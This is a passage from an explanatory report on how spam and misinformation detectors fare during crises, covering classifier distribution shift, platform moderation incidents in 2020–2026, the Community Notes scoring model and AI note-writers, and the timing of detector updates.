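Ordinary users may post in bursts during an emergency, which would make a high posting rate less suspicious, but direct evidence is lacking. Tweets about the war reached about 4 million a day in the first week, the most that Twitter would supply to the researchers, but this could be because more people were posting rather than because each person posted faster. Posting rate was also a weak signal in these data because about half of the suspended accounts had shared fewer than ten of the collected tweets. *Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023) mentions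 that Twitter unexpectedly suspended researchers who were sharing primary material from the war, but no evidence links the suspensions to how often they posted.

People also copy appeals for help. *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (Padhee, Saha and colleagues, 2020) quotes a "PLEASE SHARE" tweet from a chain of dental practices that was collecting food, blankets and insect repellent for victims of Hurricane Dorian in 2019. A filter that looks for repeated text could easily misclassify the copies as spam. Padhee and colleagues removed near-identical tweets before labelling a sample, which suggests they expected copies, but they don't report how many they found or how many were appeals. The accounts that all posted one sentence from a ceasefire campaign during the Israel–Hamas war are firmer evidence that sincere people repeat each other's words.

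*Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* (Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues, 2022) compared posts about COVID-19 from March and April 2020 with posts about other health topics from the same weeks of 2019. Each linked site was looked up in two databases that rate publishers' reliability. Contrary to expectation, sites missing from both databases made up a smaller share of links in the COVID-19 posts, 0.67 times the 2019 share on Twitter and 0.58 times in Facebook groups. On Twitter, the share of rated links that led to government and academic sites was 3.5 times as high, so people seem to have turned towards established institutions.

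If a relief fund puts up a donation page an hour after an earthquake, it's reasonable to guess that a detector would have no record of the address. But an unrated site isn't necessarily new, and an epidemic develops over weeks.

### Changes that work against each other

Broniatowski and colleagues also found that links to "not credible" sites were less common in the COVID-19 posts, at 0.37 times their earlier share on Twitter. They labelled 3,000 of the COVID-19 posts by hand to check what these ratings meant. About 20% of the posts linking to "not credible" sites contained false claims, compared with 5% of those linking to more credible sites.

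This is good evidence that a crisis need not raise the base rate of misinformation, but it leaves out rumours posted without a link. The COVID-19 tweets also all contained hashtags such as #COVID19, whereas the researchers found the earlier health tweets with a broader set of keywords. A smaller share of a much larger number of posts could still mean more misinformation in total.

A change in the base rate can help or harm a detector, and other changes can offset the effect. The table uses the same network of 100,000 accounts and the same detector, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The second row uses the factor of 0.37 only as an illustration.

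| Situation | Spammers caught | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, base rate 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Base rate falls to 0.37% | 333 of 370 | 4,980 | 6% |
| Base rate rises to 5% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 4,750 | 49% |
| Base rate 5%, false positive rate 20% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 19,000 | 19% |
| Base rate 5%, false positive rate 20%, recall 50% | 2,500 of 5,000 | 19,000 | 12% |

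If five times as many spammers arrive and nothing else changes, precision rises from 15% to 49% without any improvement in the detector. If legitimate users also start to resemble spammers, so that the false positive rate reaches 20%, precision drops to 19%. That is still higher than on an ordinary day, but the detector now flags almost four times as many legitimate users. With a base rate of 5%, precision would fall below its ordinary level only if the false positive rate passed 26%. A platform that tracked only precision could therefore conclude that its detector was working well.

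### Tests during COVID-19

Müller and Salathé provide the clearest record of a classifier going out of date in a crisis, although their classifiers sorted tweets by attitude to vaccines, not by truth. People labelled 11,893 English-language tweets, posted between July 2017 and October 2020, as positive, neutral or negative about vaccines. The researchers trained each classifier on about a year of tweets and tested it on tweets from each later 90-day period.

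The oldest classifier quickly lost 5–10% of its original F1, regained all of it by autumn 2019, then fell to about 20% below its starting point in early 2020. The recovery shows that new data can be easier to classify as well as harder. BERT scored higher than FastText, a simpler model, but lost a similar proportion of its score. Both performed worst on negative tweets. The tweets' wording suggests that opponents of vaccines changed their language faster than supporters did, but this isn't certain because negative tweets were also the rarest.

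The errors would also have changed what someone monitoring public opinion concluded. A FastText model trained in August 2018 and never retrained showed no decline in attitudes, while models retrained every 90 days showed a marked one. By the end, the old model's average was 0.3 points higher on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was smaller with BERT. The old and retrained models clearly disagreed, but none was very accurate, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

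Chen and Hasan trained classifiers of misinformation itself on data from May 2020 and tested them on data from July, September and November. BERT's high accuracy on tweets is less impressive when compared with the accuracy of a program that labels every tweet true.

| Test month | BERT's accuracy | Calling every tweet true | False tweets that BERT caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 97.8% | 97.9% | 7.9% |
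| September | 94.2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| November | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

The November result is not evidence of recovery. True tweets outnumbered false ones by 96 to 1 that month, and the scores are what one would expect from a test set with only one or two false tweets. With so few, one lucky guess can raise recall from zero to 100%.

News articles were a somewhat more reliable test. The table shows each model's F1 on false articles. ALBERT and XLNet are language models similar to BERT, and the last model uses word embeddings learned from the COVID-19 data.

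| Model trained on May articles | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| ALBERT | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| XLNet | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| COVID-19 word embeddings | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

Chen and Hasan recommend the last model as the one that generalises best, but its September score does not support this. Scores rise and fall between July and November, whereas they would fall steadily if age were the main problem, and a different model scores best each month. The batches probably differed in ways unrelated to time, and there were still few false articles, apparently only 19 in November. A model chosen for its July results could have performed badly by September.

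Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021), in *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, report a more extreme failure. They trained RoBERTa on 6,420 posts and articles about the pandemic. Its weighted F1, which averages the scores for the two classes according to their size, was 98% on other items from the same collection but 34% on COVID-19 tweets that another team had collected and labelled. The model caught nearly all the false tweets but also called about 80% of the true ones false. Labelling every tweet true would have been correct for 86% of them.

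The model may have failed on the other team's collection because it had learned to recognise health statistics and to treat other talk about the virus as false, which is the same problem as with "mask". In its training data, the most common words in true items included "cases", "tests", "deaths" and "total", which sound like official statistics, while "virus" was among the most common words only in false items. In the other team's collection, "virus" was common in true tweets too. Training made the model worse at classifying these tweets, since its weighted F1 was 46% before it had learned from any labelled examples. The second test set had only 28 false tweets, but the model made too many errors on the 172 true ones to be due to chance.

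The same failure occurs in other collections. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained a BERT-like model on each of nine datasets, mostly about COVID-19. Scores averaged 0.86 on the dataset used for training and 0.55 on the others. Models did better on datasets that resembled their training data. They also found that true items in one dataset could look much like false items in another, and when that happens, a classifier that reads only the text can't be right about both. *True or False* (2021) reports similarly sharp drops for BERT on five rumour datasets, with some scores below random guessing.

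Teaching a model the vocabulary of the pandemic does not seem to be enough for it to detect misinformation reliably. *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2021) compared fifteen language models on five datasets and found that those adapted to COVID-19 text had no significant advantage over general ones. Such adaptation prepares a model for a change in P(x), the distribution of its inputs, but can't teach it which of the new claims are false.

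Changes of topic can also be large compared with the disturbances that engineers usually test for. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) took 1,000 videos from each of three fake-news datasets and corrupted them with heavy visual noise and garbled text. The original datasets were further from each other than from their own corrupted versions, by a standard measure of distance between samples. The paper attributes this to new topics, but datasets collected by different teams also differ in other ways.

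Most of these experiments move from one dataset to another, which also changes the labellers, the sampling and often the definition of misinformation. This is a weakness because a real crisis changes none of these by itself. Müller and Salathé's results are more convincing on this point because they used one labelling scheme throughout.

### From one disaster to another

Differences in labelling also complicate the tests across natural disasters. Padhee and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 966 tweets about Hurricane Dorian to pick out informative ones, defined as requests for humanitarian help or news that help was on the way. Their work shows how well a text classifier performs in a new emergency, although the task did not involve detecting spam or judging truth.

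| Test tweets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Dorian | 88% |
| Floods in Sri Lanka | 82% |
| Hurricane Maria | 60% |
| Hurricane Harvey | 54% |

The labels are a more likely cause of the errors than the type of disaster. The model was trained on a hurricane, but it did not do worst on the floods. The tweets about the other disasters came from a public dataset that used a different definition of "informative". One tweet advertising a loose knitted top called Irma was labelled informative, apparently because the top shared its name with a hurricane. RoBERTa classified the tweet as not informative, which counted as an error.

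The mix of labels may also affect accuracy. A model that recognizes only a narrow range of informative tweets will often label tweets "not informative", so its accuracy will be high where most tweets have that label and low where few do. Padhee and colleagues don't report the mix for the other disasters.

Classifiers transfer much better when researchers make the labels consistent. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios*, Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues (2022) merged seven collections covering 53 crises and reduced their labels to two, related to a crisis or not. They kept each event entirely in either the training or the test data. The table gives the F1 for English tweets with the best of seven ways of turning text into numbers.

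| Test tweets | Trained on the same type of disaster | Trained only on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Floods | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Explosion | Not tested | 0.92 |

A classifier trained on tweets about floods and explosions did better on earthquake tweets than one trained on tweets about other earthquakes, perhaps because it had three times as many tweets to learn from. It reached an F1 of 0.86 even when the training tweets were in English and the earthquake tweets were in Spanish.

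Telling whether a tweet is about a disaster is much easier than telling whether it is true, because people mention victims, damage and rescue in most disasters. A false report of a second earthquake is as much about the disaster as a true one. But the result is encouraging for detecting one kind of spam, unrelated advertisements that people post under a disaster's hashtag.

### Spammers follow the news

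Sánchez and colleagues describe the unrelated material in searches for crisis tweets as mostly things like spam and advertising. A trending hashtag gives spammers an audience they would otherwise have to build, so the proportion of spam under it rises. At the same time, words become less useful for detecting spam, because spam posts now share them with thousands of legitimate ones.

Xu, Guan and colleagues recall a case from 2013 in *Harnessing the Nature of Spam in Scalable Online Social Spam Detection*. Shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. Many people believed it at once. The account was old, verified and widely followed, so a detector that relied on metadata would have rated the post highly trustworthy.

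Xu, Guan and colleagues also cite figures for two older collections of Twitter spam. On the first, account features gave an F1 of 94% and short sequences of words gave 70%. On the second, account features gave 79% and word sequences gave 82%. A developer who chose features based on the first collection would therefore have chosen the worse ones for the second. Neither collection concerned a crisis, but past results may be an equally poor guide to which features to trust when spammers change their methods to exploit an event.

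### When nobody knows the truth yet

A claim about a breaking event may have no label that anyone could justify, whereas a scam usually has a correct label from the start, even if the detector gets it wrong. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) suggests that each rumour can count as a new domain. If so, a rumour model is always working outside its training data, and a crisis only produces more new domains at once.

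During a crisis, the truth of a claim may not be widely known, or it may change. For the first hour after a dam bursts, only a few people nearby may know that it has. "The bridge is closed" can be true at nine o'clock and false at noon. Official advice can also change with the evidence. In March 2020, US health authorities were telling healthy people not to wear masks in public, and in April they began to recommend cloth ones. Anyone labelling a dataset by official advice would have marked "Everyone should wear a mask in shops" as misinformation in March and as accurate in April. The text, *x*, would be the same in both months, but P(y|x) would have reversed.

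Expressions of doubt are not a reliable sign of misinformation in this period. When Broniatowski and colleagues labelled posts by hand, they recorded uncertainty separately from falsehood, with "how do we know that masks work?" as an example. Credible sources acknowledged that the data were limited and major questions were still open, while unreliable sources used the same uncertainty to argue that public health measures were unjustified. A classifier that treated doubt as a sign of misinformation would flag honest scientists as well as the people misusing their caution.

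Human labellers also struggle in a crisis. In Müller and Salathé's data, they judged only whether tweets were for or against vaccines. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose to almost 0.45 and then fell to 0.36 in mid-2020. Some of the apparent decline in the classifiers' performance may therefore come from less reliable labels in the test data.

A platform can't measure its detector's error rate on disputed claims during a crisis, when it most needs to. It can count the posts the detector flags, but it can't know how many were flagged by mistake until the facts are established.

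### Signals that carry over

Some signals depend less on the subject of a post and lose less accuracy when the news changes. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019) used about 160 features of style, readability and web-page layout to detect fake political news. Its detector was more accurate in every yearly batch from 2013 to 2018 than a system with about 800,000 content features. However, the test covered web pages, and a short post has no layout of its own. The features also probably identify a kind of publisher more than a false claim, as in other tests of style.

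Publishers that imitate the genuine press are harder to detect. In *Yesterday's News*, the model that worked on articles about COVID-19 also worked on conspiracy and pseudoscience sites missing from its training data, with a Matthews coefficient of 0.42, against 0.43 on familiar material. When "questionable" sources were missing instead, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.23. The researchers think this is because questionable sources try to look like reliable ones, whereas conspiracy sites cover their own subjects. A fake newspaper that appears during a crisis would belong with the questionable sources.

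Readers' reactions may stay useful longest as a signal. Mu and colleagues had mixed results when they tested models on comments alone, but *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a more direct comparison. A classifier that used the text of news articles did worse on articles from outside the period of its training data, while one that used readers' reports about the articles did equally well in both periods. That makes sense, since people can complain that a story is made up in much the same words whether it concerns an election or an epidemic. It also fits what happened after the Chilean earthquake, when most of the false rumours were met with denials. But a report is useful only if the reader who sends it knows that the story is false, and few readers know that in the first hour of an emergency.

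## What have platforms' automated filters done in emergencies?

Researchers ran the tests described so far on posts they had collected and labelled. Platforms have run their filters during an epidemic and several wars, but they publish little about how often the filters were wrong. Most of the evidence comes from company statements and from individual cases that outsiders examined later.

### Facebook and YouTube in spring 2020

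On 17 March 2020, users complained that Facebook was blocking links to news about the coronavirus, including stories about school closures. The Associated Press reported in *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020) that Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, blamed a bug in the anti-spam system. Facebook had reportedly sent its human moderators home that week, but Rosen said the bug was unrelated to changes in the workforce. Later that day he announced that Facebook had restored all the posts.

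South China Morning Post's *Facebook says bug in anti-spam system mistook legitimate news stories* (2020) quotes Rosen as saying that a system for removing links to abusive websites had also removed many other posts, on all topics. If so, the epidemic didn't confuse the filter, and the incident is not evidence of distribution shift, though it resembles the "mask" problem, in which a filter misjudges people because they have started writing about something new. The incident still shows how false positives do harm in an emergency, because Facebook told people who tried to share news of a school closure that their post was spam. Rosen gave no figure for the number of posts removed.

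YouTube wrongly removed videos that spring because, with far fewer reviewers available, it chose to let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains this decision and says the company accepted lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety. The table combines removal totals from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* with appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

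| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos per 100 removals | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Uploaders appealed about as often as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. This suggests that the share of wrongful removals roughly doubled, though the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to much higher. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the 50% success rate doesn't apply to all removals. But many people with a good case never appeal, and they had less reason to that spring because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties that can add up to the loss of a channel) for videos that no human had reviewed.

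### Meta's lower thresholds after October 2023

Violent and graphic posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. Meta responded by lowering the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, reported that the change covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. The Board didn't list spam or misinformation, but lower thresholds would involve the same trade-off there, removing more posts that break the rules but also more legitimate ones.

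An Instagram video from November 2023 appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, with dead and injured people, including children. The caption condemned the attack. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024), Meta's software removed the video under a rule against showing visible internal organs. The software also rejected the user's appeal, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No person looked at it until the Board took up the case. Meta then said that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, and that it should have left the video up behind a warning screen either way, since the user was trying to raise awareness.

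The Board thought the lower threshold might have made this kind of error more likely, but the case is weak evidence for that, because the classifiers scored the video with high confidence and might have removed it at the old threshold too. The appeal is more troubling, because it was supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes but was decided by the classifier's own score.

In the other case the Board decided that December, the rule changed faster than the software. Meta's systems had removed a Facebook video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, because Meta prohibited footage of identifiable victims during such an attack. Jewish Insider's *Meta grapples with regulating violent content in Israel-Hamas war* (2023) reports that people then began posting such videos to condemn the attack and to answer those who denied it had happened. Around 20 October, Meta started to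 allow this, but only from accounts on a special list that gives extra protection against mistaken removals. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November. The same clip, shared for the same reason, could therefore go from prohibited to allowed within weeks, and only people could decide when to change its label.

Meta tried to limit the damage from over-removal. It withheld strikes when its software removed a video for matching one that staff had already judged to be a violation. It also added the hospital video to a bank so that identical copies would stay up behind a warning screen. Meta had described the change to its thresholds as temporary, but by 11 December, two months later, it had still not restored the old ones. The Board's decisions don't include the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed, so nobody outside the company can say whether the change did more good than harm.

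### The fake video that stayed up

Meta made the opposite error during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. On 15 June, a Facebook page that posed as a news source and had 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, labelled as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. It received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a decision from March 2026, traces what each part of Meta's system did:

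- A misinformation classifier flagged the video on the day it appeared and put it in the queue for fact-checkers, who never reached it.
- Six users reported the video nine times in all, but the software that ranks reports didn't send it to a reviewer.
- The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar video as fake. Meta extends such ratings only to identical and near-identical copies, which may be why this one escaped.
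- Meta's software could detect and label AI-generated still images, but for video it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI.

Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both countries, but left its automated systems and their thresholds unchanged. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped, because the classifier had already flagged the post. There were too few people to check it, and flagging more posts would have made the queue longer.

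Meta could have identified the page from its account data without anyone judging the video. After the Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one for belonging to someone whose account it had already disabled, and one for spam. This removed the page and the video. The Board criticised Meta for not noticing these signs on its own during a declared crisis, and said the video should have carried a label warning of a high risk of deception. It also asked Meta to apply labels much more often, get better at detecting AI-generated video, and have a team look for dangerous falsehoods without waiting for outside partners to report them.

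### How Community Notes selects a note

In January 2025, along with its decision to require more confidence before removing posts, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and have users write notes instead. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) states that the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere directly with political processes. The change matters more for other falsehoods, because Meta shows a post to fewer people when a fact-checker rates it false, but not when users add a note.

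Meta built its system on the published code of X's Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The program shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To test for this, it models each rating as

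rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *p* × *q*

Here *m* is the average of all ratings and *g* is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's position, *p*, and the note's slant, *q*, represent which side each tends to be on. The note's helpfulness score, *h*, is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain. The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings and publishes notes whose *h* is above a threshold.

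Suppose *m* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (*g* = 0), and 90 raters have a position of −1 and 10 have +1.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | Slant (*q*) | Helpfulness (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3 |

Note A has the higher average, but this doesn't raise its score because the model attributes its popularity to partisanship. The real program also pulls *h* towards zero when there are few ratings, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

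This makes it hard for one side to push through its own notes, but the program measures agreement rather than truth. In the United States, the positions it learns closely match the political left and right. In another country, they might reflect something unrelated to the main conflict, such as whether people like a particular football star. Two large groups could then agree on a false note about a minority that both dislike. Still, published notes have done well when experts checked them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

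### Most notes never appear, and the rest appear late

Most proposed Community Notes stay hidden because too few people rate them or because raters with differing views don't agree on them. The Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, cites a study of X's notes from 2021 to early 2025 in which 8.3% were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another study it cites, the delay averaged 65.7 hours from the original post. Meta said in September 2025 that about 6% of its own notes were published.

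More recent figures are lower, partly because they are medians, which a few very late notes hardly affect, and partly because they start counting some time after the post appears. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found a median of about six hours from the writing of a note to a verdict on it, excluding notes that never got one. Wack and Warren found a median of 7.3 hours between the first time someone asked Grok about a post and the first public note on it.

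These delays greatly reduce a note's effect. According to Miller and colleagues, earlier research found that reposts fall by 46% once a post carries a note. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already occurred. If other engagement falls as much as reposts do, a typical note prevents 46% of the remaining 20%, or about 9% of the total.

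Several findings suggest that notes work least well on the kinds of claims that circulate in a crisis. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) had people score how hard posts were to check. Each extra point of difficulty lowered the rate at which posts gained a helpful note during the first day by about 23%. Published notes can also disappear when later ratings upset the agreement among raters. This happened to 30.2% of the notes that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) tracked between 2022 and 2024.

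Notes can't confirm that a post is true, either, because X displays only those that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren's final sample contained 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check, and only 3.3% of them had a public note. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes vouching for questioned posts, but X's rules kept all of them hidden. After an earthquake, if people doubted a correct warning, no public note could confirm it.

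The best-known failure came during the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack. The Board cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false claims about the attack and gained more than 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts these accounts shared at the height of the riots received a note. Some of the posts may have been true, so this isn't a miss rate. The think tank Demos, quoted in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, also concluded that notes had failed to mitigate the falsehoods behind the riots, partly because users hardly ever saw them.

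### What AI note-writers have changed

Since the second half of 2025, X has let outside developers run programs that propose Community Notes, though people still rate the notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The largest AI writer is now X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who built it, report that it produced 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026.

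It works in four steps. A small neural network first picks out posts that are likely to get a helpful note, based on their content, engagement and author's history. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and draft notes, or produce no note if the post seems accurate or the sources are too thin. Other models reject weak drafts, such as one that describes a picture as old but cites a source that doesn't show the same picture. After submission, another classifier monitors the early ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, so volunteers don't waste time on them.

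Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. The Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings, which matters because ratings are scarce. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) shows that submitted notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that the total number of ratings barely grew.

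The gain in speed is modest because AI writers can work only on posts that X offers them, and X offers a post only after users have requested a note or otherwise signalled doubt. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest pool, which requires only one such signal, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. A tenth of the posts reached the largest pool within nine minutes, so a fast response is possible if someone signals doubt right away. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

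It is less clear whether AI notes are better than human ones. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026, but the two sets of notes were on different posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X for three months and collecting the human notes on the same posts.

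| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed by X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Helpfulness score, counting only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

People who saw both kinds of note slightly preferred the AI ones, but X displayed fewer AI notes because they were usually posted later and received fewer ratings. The AI notes' advantage was large for health claims but small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, which is a drawback in wars, where fake footage is common. Miller and colleagues also observe that human notes often do well on topics that change quickly or need nuanced awareness, which describes most emergencies.

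All these results measure what raters like. X trained one of its two writing models on notes that people had found helpful, so high ratings for that model's notes mainly show that the training worked. None of the three studies had experts check whether the AI notes were accurate.

X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. The AI model Grok writes a draft, and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

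### Should platforms rely on notes in a crisis?

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to exclude when expanding its notes program abroad. The Board advised against introducing notes in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict. Its reasons were delays, the chance that armed groups or governments would manipulate the ratings, and the difficulty of taking part without safety or a stable internet connection. It cited research on X's system in which 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes by acting strategically. Meta told the Board that it had made no provision for adapting or suspending notes during a crisis.

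The Board thought notes could improve debate where they are fast and numerous enough, and it preferred adding information to deleting posts. It admitted that it had little data from Meta and drew mostly on studies of X, so its advice is a precaution rather than a finding about Meta's program. Still, it seems right to expect Meta to show that the program works before introducing it in a country at war. Meta replied in June 2026 that it would consider the Board's criteria and report on its plans, but it didn't commit to excluding any particular kind of country.

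### War, protest and crisis rules in 2026

In early 2026, the United States carried out an operation to capture Venezuela's president, mass protests broke out in Iran, and a war between the United States, Israel and Iran followed. The Board noted that some people passed off AI-generated material about Venezuela and the protests as genuine, while others dismissed genuine material as fake. A detector that often flags real footage as fake makes the second problem worse, because it gives people a reason to reject that footage.

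On 3 March, X announced a rule for AI-generated videos of armed conflict. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) reports that users who post such videos without disclosing the use of AI lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. They can still post. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes that the rule covers only people whom X pays. X finds violations through Community Notes or through metadata that AI tools leave in a file. The rule should discourage people who fake war footage for money, but not those who do it for a cause. It also depends on notes that often come late and on metadata that a screen recording removes.

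European law gives regulators crisis powers but leaves most of the response to the platforms. Under Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the European Commission can act in a crisis if a board of national regulators recommends it. It can then require very large platforms to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat and to take effective and proportionate measures against it. Legislators added this article after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*. Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing one for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Article 36 doesn't set an error rate for filters or require a platform to restore its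 old thresholds by a certain date.

All the incidents described here involve disease, riots or war. They may be a poor guide to floods and storms, when fewer people take sides and fake appeals for donations may be a bigger problem than propaganda.

### The argument over automation at scale

Platforms defend automation mainly by arguing that there is too much content for people to review. YouTube argued in 2020 that checking every video with a reduced staff would have left more of the harmful ones online. Meta flags far more suspected misinformation than fact-checkers can review, as the Haifa video showed. X makes a similar argument for AI note-writers, which cover posts that no volunteer gets to, and adds that volunteers still decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, who runs the program, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

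Critics say automation shifts the burden of fixing errors onto users. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed about 50 million of their own decisions, or 30% of those that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Most of these reversals were unrelated to crises, but in an emergency even a successful appeal may come too late to help. Indicator objects that a handful of operators of AI note-writers now determine which topics and languages get corrections. The Oversight Board worries that similar models will produce similar notes and crowd out minority views, and that propagandists could run their own note-writers. Meta says it does not plan to allow AI note-writers, though people may use AI to help them write notes.

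The volume of posts is a convincing reason to flag them with software, since nobody could find the Haifa video among millions of them otherwise. It is a weaker reason to let software remove them. The hospital video needed one person to look at it, either before it came down or when its owner appealed, and a warning screen would have protected viewers in the meantime. X's answer on note-writers is also incomplete, because volunteers can only rate notes that a person or machine has already written.

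## Can a detector be updated while the crisis is still running?

A platform can update its detector during a crisis, but probably too late to stop the first false posts. It first has to notice that posts have changed, collect new ones, have people label them, retrain the detector, test it and put it into use. Researchers have found ways to shorten some of these steps, especially labelling, but they have rarely tested them under the conditions of a crisis's first hours.

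### The time budget

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly for eleven hours, and once more after 24 hours. The median tweet got half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes. In a larger sample, the median tweet's views grew by a factor of 3.75 between about 20 minutes and 24 hours, so it had about 27% of its first day's views at 20 minutes. A curve that rises with the logarithm of time fits both figures and can be used to estimate the share of views at times in between.

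Suppose that someone posts a false claim at 14:00, just after an earthquake. The times of the steps below are invented.

| Time | Step completed | Share of the post's first-day views already gone |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Software notices that posts have changed | 27% |
| 14:30 | Engineers collect new posts and choose 300 | 34% |
| 15:30 | Ten people label them, at two minutes per post | 52% |
| 15:40 | Engineers retrain the detector | 54% |
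| 16:10 | They test it | 58% |
| 16:30 | The platform puts it into use | 61% |

Even with instant labels, the update would not be ready until 15:30, after half the views. The schedule is also optimistic, because checking whether a claim is true often takes more than two minutes. If the engineers keep 100 legitimate posts for testing and the detector flags none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

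The curve describes ordinary tweets from January 2023. The median tweet in the larger sample had only seven views after half an hour. A viral post can keep spreading much longer, and about a third of tweets gained more than 10% in views between the first and third day.

Updating a detector during a crisis is most useful against scams and rumours that people repeat for hours or days, because the new version can check later posts as soon as they appear.

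### Noticing that posts have changed

Software can monitor a feature by comparing its distribution today with its distribution yesterday. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the share of today's posts in category *i*, and Q(i) is yesterday's share. If accounts less than two months old wrote 20% of posts yesterday and 50% today, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.22. If their share had risen only to 22%, D would be about 0.001.

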